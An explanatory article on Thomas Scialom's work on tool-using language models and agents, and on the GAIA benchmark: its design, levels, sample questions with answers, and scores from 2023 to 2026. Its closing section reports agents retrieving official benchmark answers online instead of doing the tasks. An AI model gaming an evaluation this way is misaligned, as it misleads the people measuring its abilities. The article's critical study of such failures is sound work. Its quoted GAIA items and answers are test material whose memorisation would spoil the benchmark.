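# Thomas Scialom on AI agents, the GAIA benchmark and progress towards general AI

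## Why Scialom expects agents to follow chat models

Thomas Scialom led the post-training of Meta's language models Llama 2 and Llama 3 and co-wrote GAIA, a 2023 benchmark that tests AI assistants on questions people find simple. He has argued in interviews that the next large gain after chatbots will come from agents, language models that plan a task, use software tools to carry it out and change the plan when a step fails. GAIA reflects similar thinking, since Scialom and his co-creators tied success on it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability.

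Before moving into AI, Scialom worked in quantitative finance for five years. In a July 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space, Scialom attributed the change to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and described a doctorate on text generation and reinforcement learning, done partly at Sorbonne University and partly at a company. Scialom's first big project at Meta was Galactica, a language model for science that came out two weeks before ChatGPT. Llama 2 followed in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. An undated speaker biography, ai-PULSE's *Thomas Scialom*, also mentions work on the coding model CodeLlama and investments in generative AI companies. *Gaia2* (February 2026), a paper on GAIA's successor, listed Scialom's affiliation as Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division.

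A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Llama 3 learned to do this from 15 trillion tokens. At that stage a model can do little except continue a text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Scialom's team used two methods for this. In supervised fine-tuning, people write requests and good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two answers, a person picks the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer people prefer. Scialom credits human feedback with practically all of the improvement, because people can judge work they could not have produced. For example, Scialom claims to be terrible at writing haiku but still able to tell which of two is better.

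In tool use, a model calls outside programs such as a search engine, a calculator or a code interpreter, and their output is added to the text the model reads before it continues. An agent does this in a loop, planning, acting through tools, reading the results and revising the plan. The loop depends on software called the scaffold, which holds the memory, runs the tools and supplies the next prompt. An agent's test score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, which makes some of Scialom's figures hard to interpret.

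### Toolformer

The language models of 2022 wrote fluently but still failed at simple arithmetic. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu et al., 2023), a paper with Scialom as last author, describes a model trained to pass such work to other programs. Earlier projects needed many human-written examples or a special prompt for each task, while Toolformer needed only a handful of demonstrations for each of five tools: a question-answering system, Wikipedia search, a calculator, a calendar and a translator.

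The method begins with ordinary web text and GPT-J, a plain language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). A prompt with a few examples gets the model to add tool calls to a passage, at places where it gives a high enough probability to a call starting. Software then runs all the calls and records what comes back. Most of the calls are pointless, so the next step is a filter, which keeps a call only if its result makes the following words easier for the model to predict. The measure of difficulty is a weighted loss:

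$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i}\,\log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here the $x_j$ are the tokens of the passage from position $i$ onward, $p_M$ is the probability that the model gives to each, and $\mathbf{z}$ is whatever stands in front of the text. The loss is high when the model gave the real words a low probability. Schick and colleagues compute it three times: with the call and its result in front, with the call but no result, and with nothing. Write $L_i^+$ for the loss with the result, and $L_i^-$ for the smaller of the other two. The call survives if

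$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

where $\tau_f$ is a margin that the researchers chose for each tool. Comparing against the call without its result makes the test stricter, since the mere mention of a topic can also help prediction. The weights $w$ fall to zero after five tokens, so a result has to help almost at once.

One passage compares two temperatures for Venus, 735 K and 499 K, and gives their ratio. Just before the ratio, the model added a calculator call dividing 735 by 499. The result, 1.47, made the text that followed much easier to predict, and the call scored 1.59, enough to pass a margin of 1.0. In a medical passage about 85 patients, 23% of a larger group, the model divided 85 by 23 and got 3.70, which has no bearing on the "65%" that comes next. That call scored −0.02. The filter measures usefulness only indirectly, through how much a result helps predict the text. A web page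 about catching a "fast train to success" led to a Wikipedia search that returned a note on a 1971 single, and this call still scored 0.92.

In the last step, the model trains on the same text with the remaining calls included. When it later generates a call, the software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and then resumes generation.

Toolformer made a large gain in arithmetic. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, it scored 40.4%, compared with 7.5% for GPT-J and 14.0% for GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger. It did less well with search, scoring 26.3% on a set of factual web questions against GPT-3's 29.0%. Schick and colleagues put this down partly to a crude search engine and partly to Toolformer's inability to reword a query or look through several results. Toolformer could also make only one call per input, and it could not feed the output of one tool into another.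 Some of the test questions are best answered with two calls. To say which team a footballer plays for now, for example, it is best to fetch today's date and then look up the team for that date.

In the same month, Scialom and a larger group at Meta published a survey of the field, *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023). They defined reasoning as breaking a complex task into simpler subtasks, and acting as calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result. They treated reasoning and tools together because each makes up for a weakness in the other: reasoning lets a model combine several tools, and tools stop a sound plan from failing because of one bad step.

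The figures they collected suggest that models lacked reasoning more than they lacked tools. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM went from 17% to 54% when prompted to write out intermediate steps, and to 58% when it also had a calculator. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 46.9% with written steps, and adding a calculator did not improve that. Mialon and colleagues named multi-step tool use as a promising direction for a generalist agent. But they thought a language model might work better as one component of a system that did its planning elsewhere, and they were unsure whether models that predict one token at a time could manage long, many-sided tasks such as writing a research paper.

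### The argument of 2024

By July 2024, with Llama 3 just out, Scialom had a fuller account of why agents should come next. In outline it runs:

1. Toolformer could not go far while the underlying models followed instructions poorly.
2. Llama 2 and Llama 3 supplied better models.
3. Above a certain level of ability, planning, backtracking and function calling begin to work in practice.
4. Connecting such models into agents then adds a great deal of new capability.

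Backtracking means returning to an earlier point when an approach fails. Function calling is now the usual name for a model writing tool calls in a format that software can run.

Scialom told Latent Space that without a good instruction-following model "the extension and the future of Toolformer is limited". The 2023 Toolformer paper lends this some support, because whether the model made a call often depended on the exact wording of the input. But Schick and colleagues traced the lack of chained calls to how they had made the training data. They sampled each tool's calls independently, so the data had no examples of one call using another's output. A model that follows instructions well can work around that gap, because it can chain tools on request without having trained on chains.

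The account of the Llama models probably makes their development look more planned than it was. In the same interview, Scialom recalled that Meta's leaders wanted their own ChatGPT as soon as possible, which would explain Llama 2 even without any plan for agents. Llama 2 also lacked some of the abilities that an agent needs. The team concentrated on helpfulness and instruction following and collected no annotations for code or reasoning. Llama 3 fits the account better. Meta trained it to use Brave Search, the calculation service Wolfram Alpha and a Python interpreter, and to make nested calls and calls over several turns, which Toolformer largely could not do.

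The argument is least specific about how much agents would add. Scialom expected "incremental and significant progress" on planning, and was "really hopeful" of gaining "some order of magnitude of scaling" from systems that plan, backtrack, navigate the web and execute code, but did not say what the order of magnitude would measure. A more definite idea in the interview is that tool use would produce new training data aimed at the model's own weak spots, at a time when people in the field were worrying that text for training would run short. For example, a model with a calculator can predict the answer to a sum, check it, and then train on the cases it got wrong.

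### The loop and the threshold

The agents that impressed Scialom in 2024 worked by prompting alone. The scaffold, which Scialom calls the "orchestrator", gives the model a task and a list of tools and prompts it for a plan. It then prompts the model to execute the first step and, once the result is in, to judge whether the step succeeded. The model then either goes on to the next step or writes a new plan.

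ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which the model alternates written reasoning with tool calls, is similar to this loop. *OpenResearcher* (2026) includes an example of this type of run. In turn 3, the AI model's notes pick out a search result about a French fashion model who might have worked at his father's restaurant, and it calls a tool to open the page and check. In turn 21, it opens another page about the same man to confirm a different detail. The difficulty is in keeping to the question over twenty steps, none of which is hard on its own.

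Scialom's evidence that this takes a threshold of ability is a pair of rough GAIA results. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored zero, and agents running on its successor, GPT-4, scored "something very significant, like 30, 40%, 60%". Scialom did not say which of GAIA's three difficulty levels these scores came from, or whether both models used the same scaffold. Two minutes later, Scialom said that on level one, the easiest, GPT-4 scored zero or about 5% alone and up to 60% inside scaffolds such as Microsoft's AutoGen. So the 60% is almost certainly a level-one score. The 30 and 40% may come from harder levels or from all three together.

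Comparing GPT-3.5 agents with GPT-4 agents shows how much a better model helps, and comparing GPT-4 alone with GPT-4 in a scaffold shows how much the scaffold helps. Together, the figures suggest that the scaffold did nothing for the weaker model but helped the stronger one a great deal, as we would expect if a model must pass a threshold of ability before a scaffold helps.

Steady improvement would also produce a jump in scores if the tasks are long. If a question takes ten steps that succeed or fail independently, and all must go right, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will answer 0.6% of such questions. At 90% per step it will answer 35%, and at 95% it will answer 60%. The score goes from almost nothing to the top of Scialom's range without any sudden change inside the model. Results from two models cannot show whether the improvement between them was sudden or gradual.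 Finding out would require testing a series of intermediate models with the same scaffold. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in much besides instruction following, so the comparison does not isolate the ability that Scialom's team had been working on.

The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to use an agent, because agents go from useless to useful either way, but it matters more for predicting what comes next. By the arithmetic above, the model that answers 60% of ten-step questions would finish a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time, so each longer kind of task would have its own threshold. Checking and replanning reduce this problem because the agent can recover from a failed step, which is a good argument for the loop Scialom describes.

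Older results roughly agree. Schick and colleagues repeated their training on smaller models and found that tools made little difference below about 775 million parameters, except for Wikipedia search, which they guessed was easier to use. According to Mialon and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning without extra training generally required a model with more than 100 billion parameters, until one team produced a 20-billion-parameter model capable of it. Models do seem to need a certain level of ability before outside help is useful. That level differs from tool to tool, and better training lowers it.

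### Thinking without writing it down

Scialom saw the prompted loop as an interim design. He called doing everything through prompts and instruction following "quite suboptimal" and said that in future a user should be able to state a task and get the result. His objection is based on how transformers, the networks behind most language models, use computation. A transformer does about the same amount of work for every token it writes, whether the token is a comma or a key step in a proof, so the only way to give a hard problem more computation is to have the model write more.

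Scialom wanted models to reason in "latent space", the internal numbers a network computes before producing its output, so that "you don't have to write all the tokens". The examples discussed were early research, such as the Universal Transformer, which can repeat a layer more times for a harder token. Scialom called the necessary training "far from now".

Part of this happened within months. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024 and o3 after it. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, without an orchestrator prompting them for a plan. Tong (2025), in *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup*, described post-training, Scialom's field, as a crucial step in developing them.

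The same approach suits agents. Mialon and colleagues had noted that many tool-using tasks come with a clear reward, for instance 1 if the model buys the right product in an online shop and 0 otherwise. Scialom, who had spoken of going "back to agents" after Llama 3, later co-wrote *ARE* (2025), which describes a platform for simulated environments of apps. The platform's benchmark, *Gaia2*, includes an automatic checker that can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts the platform among efforts to widen the range of settings in which researchers develop agents. Meta's products have also moved towards agents. In July 2026, the company's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced "a multimodal reasoning model built for agentic tasks".

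Scialom hoped that models would think without writing, but the first reasoning models did their extra computation by generating more tokens. Software can check written reasoning, an advantage that Scialom did not mention. In an example from *CheckRLM* (2026), a model looking for a film director's date of birth writes that the film is from the 1980s and suggests the wrong director. The checking software extracts the factual claims from that text and corrects the film's date to 2002 before the error spreads. It could not do this with reasoning that was never written down. Mialon and colleagues had listed interpretability among the benefits of written steps, but cautioned that a model sometimes reaches the right answer through steps that make no sense.

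Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) raised a practical version of the complaint about computation in *GAIA2*, a conference talk with Scialom as last author. They reported on models running in a plain ReAct loop, where some tasks had deadlines. Models that reason heavily, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 family, often missed the deadlines. When the simulator stopped the clock during generation, the models could do the tasks, so slowness was the main cause of the failures. Froger and colleagues concluded that agents need "adaptive compute", with fast generation for routine or urgent steps and long reasoning only when there is time for it.

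## How GAIA tests a general assistant

In 2023, researchers mostly tested language models with exams that people find hard. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of them correctly, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge and an estimated 89.8% for experts. When models caught up with one exam, researchers tended to write a harder one. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) proposed a different approach. Grégoire Mialon had also led that year's survey of tool-using models, and Scialom was the last author of both papers.

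GAIA's questions are simple for people to understand but tedious to answer, because several steps all have to come out right. Each has one short answer that software can check. Mialon and colleagues compared this with proof of work, a scheme in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution is quick to verify. Harder exams are difficult to mark because, for example, few people could judge the solution to a maths problem that only a handful of mathematicians can solve. Another model can mark them, but it cannot reliably judge a model stronger than itself, and it may favour whichever answer comes first.

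GAIA resembles a proof of work only loosely. Anyone can verify a proof of work from the solution itself, but GAIA's software has to check an answer, such as the number of patients enrolled in a clinical trial, against one that a person found earlier. Checking is easy only because people have already done the work, which took about two hours per question, or more than 900 hours for all 466. A model can also skip part of the work. GPT-4 solved some questions without web access that people had needed to browse for, mostly because it had memorised the facts it had to combine.

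### Design principles

The team wanted the questions to be simple for people but rooted in the real world, easy to interpret, hard to answer from memory and easy to use.

The real-world aim was a reaction to earlier tests of agents. In Latent Space's *Benchmarks 201*, GAIA's second author, Clémentine Fourrier of the AI company Hugging Face, said that almost all of them put a model in a closed environment and had it use very specific programming interfaces. GAIA's designers started from what they expected an assistant to do and left the choice of tools open. In the conference version of the paper, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) counted the abilities people had used to answer the 466 questions. People used web browsing for 355 questions, code or calculation for 154, images, sound or video for 138, and the reading of various file types for 129. Many questions need more than one of these.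 The agent only has to find information and never has to post, upload or book anything, because tests that required this could spam real websites.

Interpretability here means that an ordinary person can follow a model's written steps and find the mistake. One puzzle describes a Rubik's cube with a two-coloured piece missing. The clues rule out every two-coloured piece with blue, orange or red, and also the green and yellow one, so the missing piece is green and white. GPT-4 wrote that the red pieces were accounted for, but then answered red and yellow.

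GAIA's question writers had to check that the answers did not appear in plain text on the internet, to make memorised answers less useful. Models also write their own answers, since a model choosing among four options can pick the right one through faulty reasoning. When the team typed the questions into a search engine, the first page of results gave the answer to 7.4% of the easiest questions, about 11 of them, and to none of the others. The team released the answers to only 166 questions and kept the other 300 answers private for a public leaderboard. Scialom later told Latent Space that a benchmark stops being good once developers try to raise their scores on it, because they may be fitting the model to the test.

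GAIA is easy to use because a tester only has to send the question, any attached file and a standard prompt about the answer's format. The model has to finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, which software then checks for a near-exact match with the official answer.

### Three levels of difficulty

GAIA sorts its questions by the number of steps and tools that people used to answer them:

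- Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs at most one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions) generally needs between about five and ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions) can need any number of steps and tools.

One Level 1 question concerns a clinical trial that ran from January to May 2018 and looked at *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in patients with acne. The task is to find how many patients actually enrolled, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator who worked out the answer recorded these steps:

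1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the top result, nih.gov.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Click "More" and select "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the dates match.
7. Open the "Tabular View".
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment and write down the number, 90.

This took eight minutes and eight steps, three more than Level 1 normally allows, though Mialon and colleagues say the definitions are not hard limits. The count also depends on the route, since someone who knew the trial registry could skip the first few steps. The number of steps and tools also doesn't measure how hard the thinking is. Logic puzzles like the Rubik's cube one often count as Level 1, though GPT-4 and other assistants struggled with them. On average, people still take longer on higher levels, with 6.8 minutes for Level 1, 10.5 for Level 2 and 17.7 for Level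 3.

A Level 2 example comes with a picture of a pint of ice cream. The assistant has to work out how far the ice cream's butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. To get the answer, +4.6, it has to read the picture, find an old version of a web page and do some arithmetic.

One Level 3 question starts with a NASA picture of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The assistant must identify the smaller one, find that astronaut's NASA group, and work out which member of the group had spent the least time in space, excluding anyone who never flew. The answer is "White; 5876", a surname and a number of minutes. An answer that is one minute off scores zero, even if every earlier step was right. The 2023 version of the question also asked for commas in the number of minutes, although the official answer has none. The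 2024 version drops that instruction.

### How small errors add up

Exact answers leave little room for mistakes along the way. If $n$ independent steps each succeed with probability $p$, they all succeed with probability $p^n$. This is why, in the earlier arithmetic, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time answered only 60% of ten-step questions. To answer 92% of them, the score Mialon and colleagues report for people, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.2% of the time.

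By the same formula, small gains in reliability per step let an agent finish much longer tasks. An agent that is 90% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 95% reliability, the task can be about 14 steps long, and at 99%, about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes this relationship, but also reports that real models do not keep a constant accuracy over a long task and may correct their own mistakes.

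Recent agents do far better on long tasks than the formula predicts for an agent that is 95% reliable at each step. Such an agent would almost never complete a 100-step task. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 76.5% of tasks perfectly with up to 200 steps, and fewer than half with up to 100. It must have been much more reliable than 95% at each step, able to recover from errors, or both.

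Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on the kind of error. In the clinical-trial question, an agent that opens the wrong trial can notice the mismatched dates and go back. If it misreads the enrolment figure at the end, nothing later in the task will reveal the mistake.

### Writing and checking the questions

The researchers wrote the first questions themselves and gave them as examples to paid annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI, who wrote more. Each question had to be based on a reliable source, such as Wikipedia or an attached document, and have a short, unambiguous answer that would not change with time. It also had to be something a person might want an assistant to do.

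Two new annotators then answered each of the 623 candidate questions independently. Both agreed with the original answer on 55% of them, one agreed on 27%, and neither did on 18%. A question counted as valid if both agreed, or if one agreed and the other had made a mistake. By that standard, 68% were valid overall, with 75% at Level 1, 68% at Level 2 and 47% at Level 3. The team repaired the other questions where it could and removed the rest. Since 68% of 623 is about 424, around 40 of the final 466 questions were probably repaired.

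The high failure rate is partly due to exact matching. Two people can read a question differently and both give a sensible answer, but the software accepts only one. For example, a question about a web page is ambiguous if the answer differs between versions of the page and the question does not specify which one to use.

### Results in 2023

Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo. They also tested GPT-4 with AutoGPT, a scaffold that lets it choose and use tools by itself, and separately with plugins, which were ChatGPT add-ons for tasks such as browsing or running code. The last column below weights each level by its number of questions.

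| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 7.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
| Search engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

The paper's headline comparison is 92% for people and 15% for GPT-4 with plugins. The 15% comes from

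$$\frac{0.303 \times 146 + 0.097 \times 245 + 0 \times 75}{466} \approx \frac{68}{466} \approx 14.6\%$$

so GPT-4 with plugins answered about 68 questions, nearly two-thirds of them at Level 1.

This was the best machine result, but people chose the tools, which an agent is supposed to do itself. ChatGPT's plugins had no programming interface, so the researchers typed in each question by hand and picked either the code-running mode or up to three plugins, according to their best guess of what the question needed. Mialon and colleagues therefore call the score an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 could do with stable plugins that it selected itself. The score is also hard to reproduce, because plugins kept changing or disappearing from the store.

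AutoGPT is a fairer test of an independent agent, and it did badly. At Level 2 it answered one question out of 245, while GPT-4 with no tools averaged about six. It was also slow, taking 7.6 minutes on a Level 1 question and 11.7 on a Level 2 one, slightly longer than people took. Mialon and colleagues, who included Craig Swift of AutoGPT, suspected that its prompts and settings were at fault. They also describe AutoGPT's Level 1 result as disappointing compared with GPT-4 without tools, but in their figures AutoGPT scored higher there, by 14.4% to 9.1%.

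These results give mixed support to Scialom's later case for agents. GPT-4's score more than tripled when a person chose its tools, and with browsing it could reword a search when the first attempt failed. But the scaffold that chose tools automatically barely raised its overall score. Scialom's figure of up to 60% at Level 1 came from other scaffolds built within the following year.

### The human score

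The 92% score for people comes from the same two annotators who checked each question, and it counts only their answers to valid questions. A question is valid only if at least one of the two got it right, so questions that both got wrong don't count towards the human score. The method favours people because it has no similar rule excluding questions that every AI system got wrong.

Mialon and colleagues used the filter to remove ambiguous questions, with good reason. If the official answer is only one of several reasonable ones, a wrong mark means little for a person or a machine. But a question that two people get wrong may be ambiguous or just hard, and the published figures do not separate these cases.

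The size of the effect depends on how mistakes are distributed. If each checker had a one-in-ten chance of a slip on any sound question, both would slip on about 1% of questions, and leaving those out would raise the human score by only about a point. The effect would be larger if mistakes cluster on the hardest questions, which seems most likely at Level 3, where more than half of the candidate questions failed the check. If we count every candidate question and treat every disagreement as a human error, people score about 69%. That is surely too low, since many of the disagreements came from faulty questions.

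A new group of people answering the final 466 questions would have resolved the uncertainty. This uncertainty made little difference in 2023, because even 69% is far above 15%, but it matters more for later agents, which have reached 79.2% on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

The annotators all lived in the United States, and most or all had a degree, so they were not representative of the public. Their score suggests that the questions need no specialist training, but it is weaker evidence of how an average person would do.

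### Limits the team conceded

GAIA grades only the final answer. An agent that opened the wrong trial and happened to find the number 90 there would get full marks. Mialon and colleagues left the reasoning ungraded because many routes can lead to the right answer and they saw no simple way to score them. They also say that inspecting a model's reasoning can protect against memorised answers, but this helps only if somebody reads it. The later *Gaia2* checks an agent's actions as well as the end result.

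Every question is in English, and many depend on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues note that about 80% of the world's people do not speak English and about half of the web is in other languages. GAIA therefore cannot measure how well an assistant would serve those people.

GAIA's questions are also worded more precisely than real requests tend to be. Few people would specify which year's Wikipedia an assistant should consult about butterfat. With a vaguer request, a good assistant might cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one, but GAIA does not test either.

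The web also changes, so Mialon and colleagues tried to use stable sources and, where needed, to name the date or version of a page. Rounding can also help. One Level 1 question is how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at record pace, using the distance on Wikipedia. The answer is in thousands of hours, so a small correction to the page probably wouldn't change it. The team still expected some questions to break as pages vanished or answers leaked into training data, and suggested replacing the broken ones every year.

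A live web can also make an agent's results vary between runs. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that when agents retrieve live results and chain several steps together, they can answer the same question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. Scores can vary even without browsing. Mialon and colleagues reported a Level 1 score of 9.1% plus or minus 2.5 points for GPT-4 without browsing, averaged over three runs, although they considered GAIA robust to randomness in a model's output because only the final answer counts.

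## What GAIA scores have shown since 2023

The best score on GAIA rose from about 15% in 2023 to 93.36% in June 2026, slightly above the 92% that Mialon and colleagues reported for people. The scores in between are hard to line up, because teams used different questions, scaffolds and numbers of attempts. Developers can mark the 165 questions with public answers, the validation set, themselves. For the other 301, the test set, they send their answers to Hugging Face's leaderboard. (The 2023 paper gave the split as 166 and 300.)

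### From 15% to 93%

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that Deep Research, its agent for long web searches, had topped the validation ranking. Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again*, an investor's page about a rival agent, puts Deep Research's score at 72.57%. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (Jingdong CHO-EI Team, 2025) lists it at 67.36% for a single attempt, so the higher figure probably draws on several attempts per question.

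The Jingdong team's own system, JoyAgent, runs one ReAct agent alongside a team of three agents that plan, search and reason. A critic model compares their work and gives the final answer. In October 2025 it scored 75.2% on the validation set but 67.1% on the test set.

Two systems have since matched the human score on the test set. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, listed OPS-Agentic-Search as the leader with 92.36%. On 3 June 2026, the company CustomGPT.ai took first place on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* with 93.36%, or 281 correct answers to OPS-Agentic-Search's 278. According to the company's post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), fewer than six engineers built the system in five months for about 30,000 dollars, without training a model. The system uses Anthropic's Claude for reasoning, Google's Gemini for images and OpenAI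 models where they help. It checks every step and has fallbacks for when a page or tool fails, including seven ways to fetch a web page.

The newest result is lower. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 78.2% on the validation set with a scaffold that lets helper agents request new tools or a revised goal from a coordinating agent during a task. They used fast, cheap models, so the lower score doesn't mean that agents got worse. One of those models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 72.7% in a plain ReAct loop, higher than Deep Research's single-attempt score in early 2025.

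| Date | System | Question set | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | Validation | 1 | 67.4% |
| October 2025 | JoyAgent | Validation | 1 | 75.2% |
| October 2025 | JoyAgent | Validation | Best of 3 | 82.4% |
| October 2025 | JoyAgent | Test | 1 | 67.1% |
| June 2026 | CustomGPT.ai, several models | Test | Not published | 93.4% |
| October 2026 | Feng and colleagues' scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash | Validation | Probably 1 | 78.2% |

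The best systems have effectively solved GAIA. CustomGPT.ai's entry scored 97.8% at Level 1, 91.8% at Level 2 and 89.8% at Level 3, while people scored 93.9%, 91.8% and 87.3%. The lead over people means little, because on 301 questions chance can move a score this high by about three points either way. The human scores are also uncertain because they leave out questions that both checkers got wrong. More importantly, a better agent now has almost no room to score higher. Hugging Face has already closed the validation ranking as "no longer informative".

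But the 93% score came from a scaffold built to solve GAIA's hardest problems. Feng and colleagues' best system, which they also tested on other benchmarks, still missed more than a fifth of the validation questions.

### The same questions in two scaffolds

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fairer. The group, led from Princeton University, wrote software that runs any agent on a benchmark under the same conditions and records what each run costs. They used it for 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

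In the conference version of the paper, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) list 23 results on GAIA's validation set. They come from 14 models, if we count the same model with more or less reasoning as two. One scaffold, Open Deep Research, is a web research agent from Hugging Face. The other, the Generalist Agent, is the group's own design for use on many benchmarks. These are some of the results, with the cost of each run in dollars:

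| Model | Generalist score | Generalist cost | Open Deep Research score | Open Deep Research cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 64.8% | 666 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 64.2% | 122 | 35.8% | 114 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | – | – | 62.8% | 360 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 58.2% | 73 | 47.9% | 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 74 | 50.3% | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 273 | 57.6% | 1,686 |

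The top two scores represent 107 and 106 correct answers, so the more expensive run cost 5.4 times as much and got one more question right. On 165 questions, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about seven points, and the group could afford only one run for most of its evaluations. The top three results are therefore tied. Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* also breaks the scores down by level, and at Level 3 the cheaper run scored 57.7% against 42.3% for the more expensive one.

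Changing the scaffold often mattered more than changing the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 28 points lower in Open Deep Research than in the Generalist Agent, while Claude Opus 4 without extra reasoning scored 27 points higher. The gap was even larger for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 70.91% in the Generalist Agent, according to Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, and 30.91% in Open Deep Research, according to Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research*. The Open Deep Research run also cost three times as much.

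Scialom's rough figures from 2024 suggested that a scaffold can greatly raise a strong model's score. The Princeton results are consistent with this, but they also show that an unsuitable scaffold can halve that score.

Some of the low scores may come from technical faults. In Open Deep Research, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5%, half the previous version's score, and a small update is unlikely to make a model that much worse. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent can fail silently when it exceeds a provider's request limit, and that the benchmark then counts the failure as a wrong answer. The choice of search engine also affects scores. The Jingdong team got 75.2% with Google, 70.9% with DuckDuckGo and 58.8% with Bing.

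These results are from 2025. The group has since paused adding new models, according to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, and now also publishes measures of reliability.

### Whether agents repeat their successes

An agent that answers 75% of questions correctly might solve the same ones on every run or different ones each time. Princeton researchers ran 15 agents on GAIA repeatedly and rated the consistency of their outcomes from 0 to 1, with results ranging from 0.58 to 0.84. The most accurate agent, which answered 79.2% of questions correctly, was rated 0.84, but an agent with 62.8% was rated only 0.60. The weakest agent, with 12.9%, was also rated 0.84, because repeatedly failing the same questions counts as consistent.

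Reporting pass@N, the share of questions solved at least once in N attempts, can make an inconsistent agent look better. JoyAgent's score rises from 75.2% at pass@1 to 82.4% at pass@3. GAIA's marking software checks each attempt against the correct answer, but a user with a real question usually can't tell which of the three answers is right, and so wouldn't get the benefit of the extra attempts. JoyAgent's critic model is a fairer way to use extra computation, since it picks one answer before marking. It raised the pass@1 score from 71.5% for the single agent to 75.2%.

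The two JoyAgent scores also tell us something about consistency. If every question had the same 75.2% chance of success, three attempts would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.752)^3 \approx 98.5\%$$

of them at least once. The real figure is 82.4%, so the failures must be concentrated on certain questions. As a rough model, suppose that JoyAgent always solves some questions, never solves others and solves the rest half the time. The published scores then imply that it always solves about 66%, never solves 15% and is at the mercy of chance on 19%. It would get about 68% right three times out of three. So the same agent could score 82%, 75% or 68%, depending on whether it needs to succeed once, on average or every time.

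The last figure is the relevant one for many uses. El Filali and Bedar argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) that an agent that fails intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average score is high.

### What a high score can hide

Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to be hard to game, partly because the answers did not appear in plain text on the web. But they published the validation set's answers, so an agent with a search tool can now look for those answers instead of doing the tasks.

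When Kapoor and colleagues examined the logs from AssistantBench, another test of web research, they found eight cases in which agents got the official answers online, from either the dataset on Hugging Face or a research paper. They did not do this analysis for GAIA, so we don't know how often it happens there, but GAIA's public answers are also on Hugging Face.

CustomGPT.ai blocks its agent from GAIA's datasets and requires it to use live tools before it answers. This helps, but the agent could still find copies on other pages or recall answers from its training. Hugging Face asks developers not to repost the validation questions or train on them. Red Cell Partners seems to have misunderstood this, since it describes the set as questions that let participants train their models.

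JoyAgent's eight-point drop from the validation set to the test set may be a sign of such problems. The mix of levels explains almost none of the drop, because the two sets have nearly the same proportion of questions at each level. If JoyAgent had kept its validation score at each level, it would have scored about 75% on the test set. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 16. Either leaked answers or ordinary tuning could be responsible. The Jingdong team compared search engines, models and arrangements of agents on the validation questions, and a set-up that wins such a comparison usually does a little worse on new questions.

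The test set is safer, but a team could still cheat by working out the answers to its public questions by hand. Reading an agent's reasoning might expose this, but Hugging Face makes submitting the reasoning optional. This doesn't show that a leading team has cheated, but a score alone can't rule it out.

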